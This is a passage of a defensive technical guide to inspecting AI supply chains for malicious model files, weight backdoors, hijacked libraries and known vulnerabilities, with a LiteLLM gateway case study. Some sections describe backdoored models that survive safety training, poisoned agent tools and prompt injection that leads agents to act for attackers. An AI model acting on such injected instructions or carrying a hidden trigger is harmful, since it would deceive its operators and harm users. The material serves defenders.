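# Inspecting AI software for backdoors, tampered code and vulnerable libraries

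## What an AI system is built from and who could tamper with it

Most of the software in an AI system comes from outside the organisation that operates it. A company that offers a chatbot, for example, has usually written only a small part of the code. It relies on a language model that another organisation trained, a framework for running the model, and all the libraries that the framework needs. The system's supply chain includes everyone and everything that produces or delivers a part before it reaches the user. Anyone in that chain can introduce a flaw, deliberately or by mistake, that affects everyone downstream.

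Inspecting AI software means looking inside those parts, mostly without running them, before they go into service. Much of the method comes from ordinary software security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, points out that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and adds dependencies of its own, such as third-party data, models and plugins. A reviewer therefore needs tools for checking these added dependencies as well as familiar security tools, and some of the new tools barely exist yet.

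### One ordinary pipeline

Suppose a team at an insurance company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies. Training a language model from scratch costs far too much, so the team goes to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and downloads one that somebody else has trained.

An AI model arrives as a folder. Its biggest files hold the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores these numbers as plain data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, instead stores a list of instructions. A small virtual machine inside Python carries them out to rebuild the saved object in memory, a process called deserialization. Some of those instructions import a Python function by name and call it. Legitimate models need this to reconstruct complicated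 objects, but the same mechanism can call a function that runs operating-system commands. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025.

The weights come with several smaller files. A configuration file specifies the model's dimensions and the type of network to build. Tokenizer files define how to split text into tokens, the units that the model reads. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text that goes into the model. Some publishers also bundle Python code for a network design that the standard libraries do not support, and the loading library will run that code if the user permits it.

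The team now fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on the team's own examples. This step brings in data (such as past letters to customers and a public set of sample dialogues), a training script probably adapted from a tutorial, and frameworks such as PyTorch, which do the numerical work. The output is often an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the original model. LoRA is the best-known method for making one.

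Before serving the model, the team shrinks it with a quantiser, which rewrites the weights at lower numerical precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. The quantiser may save the result as GGUF, a format that stores the weights with metadata and a chat template. A compiler may then translate the computation graph, the network of operations that the model applies to its input, into instructions for a particular chip. The team puts everything into a container, an image of an operating system, libraries and server program that runs the same way on any machine. A gateway in front of the container receives each request, checks the user's key and forwards the request to the right model. Gateways hold the credentials for every service behind them, which makes them attractive to thieves, and attackers have compromised LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. If the assistant can also look up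 a claim or send an email, the team has connected it to tools, often through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services.

The insurer's staff wrote perhaps a few hundred lines of all this.

### The attackers

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what access they have and what they want. For the insurer's pipeline, attackers mostly want to run code on the machine that loads a part, steal credentials from it, or change how the model behaves. Running code is often a way to steal credentials, since the machines that load models tend to hold cloud keys and private data.

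The attacker with the least access is a stranger who publishes a model from a free account. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that ran code on the victim's machine to collect system details, steal credentials or give the attacker remote control. An earlier study they cite found that the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. A stranger has to attract downloads, usually by exploiting someone else's reputation. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the open security community's list of language-model risks, includes a case in which a popular model, WizardLM, is removed and an attacker uploads a fake with the same name that contains malware. The same entry covers PoisonGPT, whose makers needed no malicious code. They edited the model's parameters directly so that it would spread misinformation, then got it past Hugging Face's safety features.

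An attacker who hijacks a trusted package is in a much better position, because the victims already install the package and update it automatically. In the last week of December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch also received a malicious dependency. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists this case and a compromised release of Amazon's coding assistant. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a slower technique that requires no hijacking, in which the attacker publishes a harmless component, lets it gain users, and then pushes a malicious update. This works because teams examine a dependency most closely when they adopt it, and a review done only then cannot catch a later update.

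An insider has legitimate write access to the training code, the data or the weights. An outsider who has stolen an employee's password has the same access in practice, and the files look the same in either case. Insiders don't need to get anything past a scanner that checks incoming files. They can change a line in a data-loading script, or swap one set of weights for another, and leave the rest of the system as it was. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor during training, particularly when the victim has outsourced the training to a more powerful party. Outsourcing gives that party's staff the same access as insiders.

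A compromised build service alters a component after it has been inspected but before it is used. The source code and original weights are clean, but the output of the converter, compiler or container registry is different. Security researchers at HiddenLayer showed that attackers could do this through a service that converted Hugging Face models to the safetensors format, a step people took for safety. MITRE describes a container attack in which the attacker pushes a manipulated image to the victim's registry under an existing name, and automated pipelines then fetch it without anyone deciding to.

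The newest member of the list is an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, install software and edit files with the permissions of whoever deployed it. An agent can do an attacker's work without having hostile aims. Vassilev and colleagues describe how hostile text in a web page or document can make an agent that reads it take actions the attacker chose. In slopsquatting, attackers register plausible library names that coding assistants have invented, then wait for someone to install them. Attackers can also poison an agent's tools, and MITRE records that adversaries have used a poisoned MCP server to steal users' private data. A trusted colleague's commit is therefore now weaker evidence that a change is safe, since the colleague's agent may have written the change after reading something it should not have trusted.

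MITRE gives every technique a maturity label, which can help the insurer judge how seriously to take each of these. Compromised software, data, models and agent tools all have the highest label, "Realized", which marks techniques used in real incidents. Container registries are one step lower, at "Demonstrated", and hardware is lower still, at "Feasible". The labels don't show how often attacks occur, but they do suggest that a team short of time should start with packages and model files and leave the chips for later.

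### Three different things to look for

Because of these attackers and ordinary human error, a reviewer must look for malicious code, hidden model behaviour and accidental vulnerabilities. Checking for one gives very little information about the other two.

A scanner for pickle files reads the file's instructions and looks for function calls that malicious code might make, such as opening a network connection, reading a password file or starting another program. The weights are just numbers and contain no such calls, so a model can pass the scan and still contain a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Saving the same model as safetensors removes the risk of code in the weight file but leaves the backdoor intact, because the format preserves the weights exactly. Vassilev and colleagues write that artifact scanning in general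 helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding the damage from a poisoned model requires new methods. The insurer also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, because researchers have built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Accidental vulnerabilities have no suspicious connection or disguise to detect, because nobody put them there on purpose. Even in a library with no malicious code, careless parsing code can still let a stranger take over the server. The standard check compares each library's name and version with published advisories, which are public notices of known flaws. A package that someone hijacked this morning passes this check because it has no advisory yet.

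Testing the model by talking to it fails in a similar way. A payload that runs when the file loads finishes running before anyone types a question, and a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase stays inactive unless a question contains that phrase.

The remedies also differ, which is a practical reason to keep the findings separate. A vulnerable library needs an upgrade. Malicious code that has already run requires isolating the machine and replacing every credential on it. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* notes that a poisoned model can't be patched, so the owner has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it.

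Some files fit more than one category. MITRE's current definition of an unsafe AI artifact covers chat templates, tokenizer metadata and configuration, and does not require an attacker to exploit a software flaw. The file can use a feature as its designers intended and still change what the model reads or how an agent acts. A malicious chat template, for example, is code that does harm by changing the model's behaviour, so a scanner that searches only for dangerous system calls will find nothing wrong in it. The risk is not just theoretical, since researchers have documented malicious GGUF models.

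### Static and dynamic, white-box and black-box

Static analysis examines code or a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the code, or loads the file, in an isolated environment and records which files it opens, which addresses it contacts, and which programs it starts.

Static analysis can examine code that would rarely run. If a payload is set to run only on a certain date or on a certain company's network, its instructions are still in the file. But the analyser must work out what those instructions would do, and an author who wants to hide this can make that hard. Dynamic analysis records what the program actually does, but only in one run under one set of conditions, so it can miss a payload whose trigger date hasn't arrived.

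Static analysis and enforcement during loading work well together. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that statically analyses a machine-learning library's source code to build an allowlist of the functions a benign model from that library would need in order to load. When a model file is loaded, PickleBall blocks any function not on the list. This enforcement slowed loading by about 2.6%.

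A second distinction is how much access someone has to the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and a black-box attacker as one who can at most send queries and read the answers, with a range of gray-box cases in between. The same terms apply to defenders. A white-box inspector has full access to the source code, files, computation graph and weights. A company that rents a model through a web interface has black-box access and can only test the model's behaviour. The insurer falls in between, because it has the weights and can read every number in them, but almost certainly lacks the original training data and training code, so it cannot check how the weights were produced.

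Static inspection does find malicious code in model files, so OWASP's 2025 entry, which calls models "binary black boxes", goes too far in warning that "static inspection can offer little to security assurances". The warning is closer to the truth for the weights, because nobody can look at a few billion numbers and see what they mean. Vassilev and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers internally, among the proposed ways of finding a weight backdoor. Their fallback is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application so that a bad output can do little harm.

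### False alarms and misses

Every check makes two kinds of error: false positives, which flag something harmless, and false negatives, which pass something harmful. Kellas and colleagues give an example of each. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a language-analysis model with more than a million downloads. To confirm that it was harmless, the researchers had to go through the model's operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that produced it, which few users will do. The researchers also built two malicious test models, and both got past two leading scanners.

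False positives do more damage than their rate suggests, because nearly everything a reviewer examines is harmless. PickleBall rejected all 84 malicious models in its authors' test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 benign ones, so its false positive rate was 20.2%. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 1,000 is malicious, and run 100,000 models through a check with those rates. It stops all 100 malicious models, and with them about 20,200 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Roughly one rejection in 200 is a real attack. In general, if a fraction *p* of the items is malicious, and the check flags a share *t* of the malicious items and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the chance that a flagged item is malicious is

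*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the answer depends mostly on *f*. A team that gets 200 false alarms for each real one will learn to click through the warnings, and the check will then fail, however high its detection rate.

The perfect score on the malicious models, with no misses in 84 tries, is still compatible at the 95% confidence level with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%. That limit holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test set. Some of the test attacks were synthetic, and attackers adapt to the checks they know about.

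### Why no analyser can settle every case

Better engineering can lower both error rates, but there is a mathematical limit to what static analysis can do. A perfect analyser would take any program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether running it would ever send out the machine's passwords. For any program *Q*, someone could write a wrapper that runs *Q* inside an emulator with no outside connection, waits for *Q* to finish, and then sends out the passwords. The wrapper leaks the passwords if *Q* finishes and never leaks them if *Q* runs forever. Running the analyser on the wrapper would therefore determine whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program, so the perfect analyser cannot exist.

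Rice's theorem extends the argument beyond passwords to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones, which have the same answer for all programs.

A real analyser must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer. Some analysers cover every behaviour the program could have, plus some it could not, so they miss nothing within their model but raise false alarms. Others report only what they can confirm, which keeps their alarms credible but means they miss some attacks. Most commercial tools combine the two approaches.

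The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a reviewer may still be able to judge a particular file, which may be ten lines long and perfectly clear. Defenders can also avoid the problem. If a team accepts only weights in a format that cannot contain a program, it does not need to work out what a program in the file would do. An allowlist works on a similar principle. Whether a file is dangerous may have no computable answer, but the loader can check whether the file calls anything outside the list at the moment of the call. This check also rejects some harmless files.

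A tester cannot feasibly find an unknown trigger for a backdoor in a network's weights by trying every possible input. The number of inputs is finite because their length is limited, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of just 20 tokens.

### How MITRE, NIST and OWASP sort the attacks

A reviewer who writes up a finding usually has to file it under an existing classification. The three most widely used classifications define supply-chain attacks differently because each serves a different purpose.

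MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's steps. In the 2026.07 release of ATLAS, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) is a way of gaining initial access, with six sub-techniques named after the compromised part: hardware, AI software, data, model, container registry and AI agent tool. A separate entry, User Execution (AML.T0011), covers the moment when the compromised part takes effect. A malicious model file therefore gets at least two labels, one for how it arrived and one for what happened when somebody loaded it. This suits incident investigators reconstructing a sequence of events.

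NIST's scheme is much narrower. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse added for generative systems), and put supply-chain attacks in an extra class, NISTAML.05. The index lists only one attack in that class, model poisoning. The chapter on supply chains also discusses data poisoning, but the index files it under availability and integrity. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that hijacked libraries matter, but their subject is attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which a hijacked library does not. Many supply-chain findings therefore have no NIST identifier. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), encountered this problem in its guidance on AI supply chains, which maps risks to the NIST taxonomy only "where applicable", and to the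 ATLAS entry in general. Anyone citing the identifiers should also know that since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

OWASP ranks risks for people who build applications. Its August edition (OWASP, 2026) puts Supply Chain fourth, down from third in 2025, and Data and Model Poisoning fifth. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incident records, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Supply Chain's drop is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk, because the ranking method is new and because Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed other risks down.

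OWASP defines supply-chain risk the most broadly of the three. Its 2025 entry includes outdated components, unclear licences and suppliers' privacy terms, none of which requires an upstream attacker. But the 2026 list covers models only as components of an application, and a separate OWASP list covers agents, which are models that act on their own. The table shows where some typical findings fall.

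| Finding | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked Python library | AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | No identifier | Supply Chain |
| Pretrained model with a weight backdoor | Model (AML.T0010.003) | Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning |
| Poisoned public dataset | Data (AML.T0010.002) | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013), outside the supply-chain class | Data and Model Poisoning, and Supply Chain |
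| Old library with a known flaw and no attacker upstream | Not a supply-chain compromise | No identifier | Supply Chain |
| Poisoned agent tool | AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | No identifier, though the text mentions third-party plugins | Mainly the separate list for agents |

ATLAS is the most useful of the three for planning a review, because its sub-techniques are close to a list of parts to inspect. It doesn't cover accidental flaws, but OWASP does. Neither is detailed enough to list individual files, which the insurer's reviewer has to examine.

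### Part by part

| Part | How someone could alter it | Inspection that could show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Buy a lapsed web domain that a dataset links to and replace the content; add poisoned examples; corrupt the labels | Compare file hashes (digital fingerprints) with those the provider published; search for anomalous examples. Hashes do not help if the poison was there from the start |
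| Training code | Edit the script, or the code that feeds it data | Review of every change; static analysis; comparison of the code that ran with the code that reviewers approved |
| Frameworks and libraries | Hijack a release; register a look-alike or AI-invented name; exploit an accidental flaw | Bill of materials checked against advisories; comparison of the package with its public source; data-flow analysis for unknown flaws |
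| Weights and adapters | Hide code in a pickle file; train or edit a backdoor into the numbers; swap the whole file | Pickle scan for code; signature check for a swap; white-box inspection of the numbers for a backdoor, with no guarantee |
| Configuration and tokenizer | Point the loader at other code; change how text maps to tokens | Line-by-line comparison with the original publisher's files |
| Chat template | Insert text that the user never sees, perhaps only in certain conversations | Reading it as code; comparison with the publisher's version; trial conversations in isolation |
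| Bundled code | Add a payload that runs when the model loads | Static analysis and reading by a person; loading in an isolated environment |
| Computation graph | Add a branch that reacts to a trigger, independently of the weights | Comparison of the graph with the declared design |
| Compiler, quantiser or converter | Change the model on its way through | Provenance attestation; a second build on a separate machine; comparison of the graph before and after |
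| Container | Overwrite a trusted image under its existing name | Fetching by content hash instead of by name; signature check; scan of the libraries inside |
| Gateway | Hijack a release; redirect traffic or copy credentials | The checks for libraries; review of the routing settings; an isolated run that records outgoing connections |
| Agent tools | Put hostile instructions in a tool's description; change a remotely hosted tool after approval | Reading of descriptions and code; comparison at each update. For a remote tool, only its behaviour is visible |

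## Listing the components and checking libraries for known vulnerabilities

Checking for known vulnerabilities is the most routine part of a review and the easiest to automate. The reviewer lists everything in the system, including the libraries that other libraries pull in, and compares each name and version with published advisories. Most matches don't matter, so the reviewer then finds out which flaws the application can actually reach. The team patches each remaining flaw, limits what an attacker could do with it, or accepts it. This procedure cannot catch newly hijacked releases or flaws nobody has discovered yet.

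### Building the list

The insurer's team chose perhaps 30 Python libraries by name. Those libraries need other libraries, which need still others, so the installer may fetch several hundred packages. The packages the team didn't choose are called transitive dependencies, and an attacker can use a flaw in them just as well as a flaw in the chosen libraries.

Python projects often list their dependencies in requirements.txt, which names the libraries the team chose and usually allows a range of versions for each. A lock file records the exact version of every package after a package manager has worked out the whole set. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) shows that the contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) depend heavily on which file a tool reads. One example is gym, a popular OpenAI library for reinforcement learning,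 whose requirements file lists 15 dependencies. Syft and Trivy, two common tools for producing SBOMs, found only the five that the file pins to one exact version. Given a lock file for the same project, both tools found the same 32 dependencies.

Across the Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects in the study, the two tools always agreed with each other and with the lock file. The study also used the lock file as the standard for correct answers, so this agreement mostly shows that the tools copy the file correctly. Python projects may not have a lock file to copy. The study's script generated lock files for only 42 of the 220 Python projects that lacked them, largely because the package manager it used doesn't suit every project.

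A list made from source files can also differ from what ends up in the container. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued in July 2026 with partner agencies from over a dozen countries, therefore calls for each list to record whether it was made before, during or after the build. It also calls for lists to include every transitive dependency and to distinguish what their authors don't know from what they are withholding. This is meant to let people conclude that they are safe from a new flaw if the affected component isn't on their list, but few AI systems have a list complete enough for that.

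### What a list for an AI system adds

CISA's guidance allows an ordinary bill of materials to leave out files that aren't code, so a list could follow the guidance without mentioning the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA wrote in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. CISA's 2026 document leaves the details to separate guidance from the G7.

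That guidance came out in May 2026, eleven months after BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the entries into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. All of it is voluntary. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does oblige manufacturers of digital products to provide an ordinary bill of materials.)

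CycloneDX and SPDX are the two widely used formats for component lists, and both can include AI models and datasets. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal on GitHub for a tool that checks these lists, maps a model to the CycloneDX component type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset to the type "data". SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0.

| Entry | In CycloneDX | In SPDX 3 | Use to a reviewer |
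| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card | AIPackage | Shows which systems use a model that someone has just reported as malicious |
| Dataset | Component of type "data" | DatasetPackage, linked by "trainedOn" | Shows which models to recheck if a dataset proves to be poisoned |
| Base model | Ancestor in the component's pedigree | "descendantOf" relationship | Traces a flaw inherited through fine-tuning |
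| Licence | Licence field | Licence relationship | Shows whether the team may use and modify the model |
| File hash | Hash field | "verifiedUsing" property | Shows whether the file on the server is the one the team reviewed |

The hash is the most useful of these for security, because two people who download a model under the same name a month apart may get different files. The G7 guidance suggests hashing the weights, the model file or other related artifacts. It doesn't mention the chat template, so the insurer should hash every file in the model folder.

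The base model and dataset entries are harder to verify than hashes, which a reviewer can recompute. The reviewer usually has to rely on the publisher's account of what a model was trained on. There is also no large database of model advisories to check these entries against, so they help mainly after someone has announced a problem. The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials does little for security unless it is connected to scanners and advisories.

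### What the lists miss

Some Python packages contain compiled C or C++ libraries that package maintainers copied in from elsewhere, and a list of Python packages doesn't show those libraries. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python. Only 1,878 packages contained any, but these affected 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

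The version number of a bundled library does not reliably show whether that copy is vulnerable. Some copies come from Linux distributions, which often repair an old version without moving to a new one, a practice called backporting. The package igraph, for example, ships a copy of the XML library libxml2 taken from Red Hat's distribution. For one flaw in the text-matching library PCRE2, 61 of 70 packages looked vulnerable by version number, but only two were.

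Alexopoulos and colleagues' tool, PyXSieve, avoids this problem by identifying the exact build. Python's packaging tools change a library's metadata but not its machine code, so PyXSieve hashes the machine code and looks for the same hash in a database of past Linux packages. If there is no match, it calls the library's own version function. That step runs code from the library, so it belongs in an isolated environment. On a benchmark of 217 compiled files, every vulnerability that PyXSieve reported was real, compared with at most a third for each of four other tools. The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because the right answers for 188 of the files came from PyXSieve's own hash matches. But the researchers checked 97 of the harder cases, those with no hash match, by hand and found no errors.

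Package authors could declare the libraries they copy into their packages. Since September 2025, auditwheel, a tool many of them use to copy these libraries, has been able to write a bill of materials into the package. The bill covers only libraries copied from Linux packages, so it omits those the author compiled from source.

Some of NVIDIA's GPU libraries are installed as Python packages, and others come with the container's base image. The driver is normally installed on the host machine, so a scan of the container won't find it. The reviewer has to list the host's components separately and check NVIDIA's security bulletins.

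Some models aren't in the container. Libraries that load models commonly take a model's name and download its files the first time the program runs, after any scan of the build has finished. The insurer can specify the exact revision of each model in its own code, download the files during the build, and block the server from fetching others.

### Matching versions to advisories

Advisories come from several databases. The CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and a list of affected products. GitHub keeps its own database, organised by package, with identifiers that begin with GHSA. Many flaws appear in both databases, so a scanner has to recognise the duplicates.

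The scanner looks up each component by an identifier. A package URL, or PURL, gives the ecosystem, name and version, as in pkg:pypi/litellm@1.83.7. The older CPE scheme identifies a product by vendor and name. If the component list uses one scheme and the advisory another, the scanner may find no match even though both describe the same library. After a clean scan, the reviewer should therefore check that the scanner recognised the components.

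Severity is usually expressed as a CVSS score from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counting as critical. The base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help, and how much damage follows. It does not measure the chance of an attack. A separate score, EPSS, estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, and CISA maintains a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. None of these accounts for how a particular company uses the library.

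A scan of any sizeable project produces many alerts. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, the scanner Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities across 496 projects, or about 11 per project. The researchers inspected 16 projects by hand and confirmed only nine of 113 reported vulnerabilities. They call this a false positive rate of 92.0%, meaning the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless items that were flagged. The false alerts usually occurred because a project contained the vulnerable library but never used the vulnerable part. One Ruby project got ten alerts for a large web library, mostly about attacks over HTTP, but never loaded the modules concerned.

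### Testing whether the application can reach the flaw

Reachability analysis tries to remove such alerts automatically. The analyser builds a call graph, in which each function is a point with arrows to every function it can call. It then follows the arrows from the program's entry points, such as the main function or the code that handles web requests. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the analyser reports the flaw as unreachable.

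The result depends on which arrows the graph includes. *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking vulnerabilities, discards arrows that mean only that a package contains a function, because otherwise every function in an imported package would look reachable. It also leaves out test code, which tends to import everything. The analyser also needs the name of the vulnerable function, which most advisories give only in prose, if at all. Go's vulnerability database is an exception. Zhou and colleagues used it to automate the check on 12 Go projects, which reduced the number of alerts from 121 to 31.

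In the 16 projects inspected by hand, checking for calls to the vulnerable functions cut 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine confirmed vulnerabilities. The other 33 remaining alerts were false alarms. It's also hard to tell whether the check missed any real vulnerabilities, because the manual inspection relied partly on the same kind of search. If both overlooked a call, the flaw would be counted as a false alarm correctly removed.

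Alexopoulos and colleagues joined the call graphs of Python packages to those of the compiled libraries inside them. Starting from flaws in popular libraries, they found 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version of another package, but only 312 of these had a call path to the flaw. Most of this 92% reduction comes from one package, the image library Pillow, which accounts for 3,424 of the 3,831. Its flaw is in code for drawing fonts, which many of its users probably never call. Without Pillow, the count falls from 407 to 208, so checking reachability removes only about half.

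### How many real flaws it loses

These studies measure how many alerts disappear. Finding out how many disappear wrongly requires running the program to check whether the "unreachable" code runs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports this test on two small Python programs, using a call graph from the open-source analyser Joern. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis classed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. In Sublist3r, which searches for web subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions classed as unreachable ran.

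Those error rates are very high, but they aren't an estimate for Python in general. The researchers tested only one analyser, and they picked programs in which Joern disagreed with a call graph that other researchers had drawn by hand. The analyser failed on calls made through variables. For example, the terminal program asciinema has several commands, such as record and play. It stores the code for the chosen command in a variable and later calls whatever the variable holds. The analyser finds the call but can't tell what it leads to, so it draws no arrow, and everything beyond that point looks unreachable. Restoring four missing arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

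AI software often determines which code to call only as it runs. A loading library may read the model's type from a configuration file and look up the matching code in a table, and a program can import a module whose name it works out at runtime. PyTorch adds another difficulty because its Python functions rely on compiled C++ and GPU code for most of the work, and it selects the exact routine according to the hardware and the type of number. A call graph of the Python code stops where the compiled code begins. Joining it to a graph of the compiled code helps, but if a call is missing from the Python graph, the joined graph still misses the code that call leads to.

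Wider measurements are less extreme but still poor. PyCG, the Python call-graph tool that Alexopoulos and colleagues used, found about 70% of the calls in graphs drawn by hand. In a separate test, it found only 49% of the calls researchers observed while running 39 projects, according to a survey by Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski. Most of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, which matter less for a flaw in a library. The survey also cites a tool for JavaScript packages that missed 47.6% of the cases people found by hand.

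An analyser could report "unknown" where its call graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried such a rule, and it caught 62 of the 113 wrong answers in asciinema. But it caught none of the five wrong answers about security warnings, although all five pieces of code had run. The missing arrow was usually several calls away, outside the part of the graph that the rule checked.

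A path from the application's code to a flaw is good evidence that the flaw matters, especially if a test run confirms it. Finding no path is much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, so it can justify fixing something else first, but not closing the alert. Running the application's tests while recording which functions execute is an easy second check, and any "unreachable" function that runs becomes a higher priority.

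### Why speed matters: the LiteLLM gateway

In April 2026 the maintainers of the LiteLLM gateway disclosed an SQL injection vulnerability, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks a caller's key. A program has this kind of vulnerability when it pastes outside text into a database query in a way that lets an attacker change the query. Sysdig explained that anyone who could connect to the gateway could attack it, because the check ran before the gateway had decided whether to let the caller in.

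SecurityWeek dates the advisory to 20 April. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) notes that attacks began about 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a public advisory database. A team that scanned every Monday could easily have been attacked before its next scan. In SC Media, a Sysdig director put the average time to exploitation in 2025 at 23 days. Sysdig sells attack-detection tools, so it has an interest in the trend, but the attack it observed is reason enough to check for new advisories daily.

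A second problem affected people who had already upgraded. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. The maintainers fixed the flaws in stages, so an early upgrade didn't fix all three.

| LiteLLM release | What it fixed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.82.0 | The direct route from an ordinary account to running code | The route through administrator rights; the SQL injection |
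| 1.83.7 | The SQL injection | The flaw that let users promote themselves; a weak sandbox for custom code |
| 1.83.10 (22 April) | Both of those | Some ways to get a key with excessive permissions |
| 1.83.14 (25 April) | The rest of the three-flaw chain | A login bypass in certain configurations |
| 1.84.0 | The login bypass | Further hardening, which came in 1.84.3 |

LiteLLM's notice about the SQL injection listed 1.83.7 as the first fixed version and recommended 1.83.10. Both versions fixed that flaw, but neither contained the full fix for the chain. The version to install is the highest one that any open advisory requires, here at least 1.84.0.

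A scanner might not have helped in time. Obsidian was still asking for CVE numbers on 6 May, eleven days after the complete fix, although the code changes had been public since April. Attackers can study a public fix to work out the flaw, and LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. Customers with access get more time, but everyone else may have to wait for an advisory after a fix exists. Regular upgrades are the only protection during that period.

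The scores were also a poor guide to urgency. The SQL injection scored 9.3, lower than the chain's 9.9, but it was the one attackers targeted within days. Unlike the chain, it didn't require an account, so anyone who could reach the gateway could exploit it.

### From alerts to a repair list

Teams normally patch a vulnerable library, though an upgrade can break other software and may need testing first. If the team can't upgrade immediately, it can mitigate the flaw by closing the network port, turning off the affected feature, or applying a workaround, such as the setting LiteLLM's maintainers offered to block the path to the vulnerable query. It can also accept a flaw for a while and record the reason. VEX, a companion format to the bill of materials, lets a supplier state that a flaw does not affect its product, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it is only a format for the claim,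 and somebody still has to do the analysis.

In this invented example, the insurer's list contains 412 components: 318 Python packages, 71 Linux packages, 16 compiled libraries copied into Python packages, and 7 models, adapters and datasets. Scanning the Python and Linux packages gives 46 alerts, and the compiled libraries add 18, for a total of 64. Nine are duplicates, and 12 are for flaws that a backported fix has already repaired. That leaves 43 flaws. The call graph has a path to 11 of them and no path to 20. For the other 12, the advisory names no function, so it is unknown whether a path exists.

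| Order | Flaws | Why they rank here | What the insurer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 in the gateway, LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Someone upgraded it for the SQL injection and stopped there; it holds every key | Upgrades today to a release with all the fixes; checks the logs and replaces the keys if anything looks wrong |
| 2 | 2 in a copied image library | Customers upload photos, and a test run reached the faulty code | Pauses uploads; installs a rebuilt package within two days |
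| 3 | 1 in the code that loads models | Only staff can load a model | Loads no new models until the upgrade passes its tests |
| 4 | 12 unknown | Nobody has shown that they are harmless | Makes the easy upgrades now; runs tests to see which code executes |
| 5 | 4 in internal services | An attacker already inside could crash the service but not read data | Accepts them until the next release |
| 6 | 20 with no path | The call graph may be wrong | Includes them in the monthly upgrade |

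A flaw scoring 9.8 in a spreadsheet library would have ranked first by severity alone, but it is one of the 20 with no path. The insurer moves it down the list rather than deleting it, because the analyser could have missed a path. If each "no path" answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, about two of the 20 flaws will be reachable on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one is reachable is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. In practice the errors cluster, because one missing arrow hides everything beyond it, so the analyser may be right about all 20 or wrong about half a dozen.

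## Detecting hijacked and malicious packages

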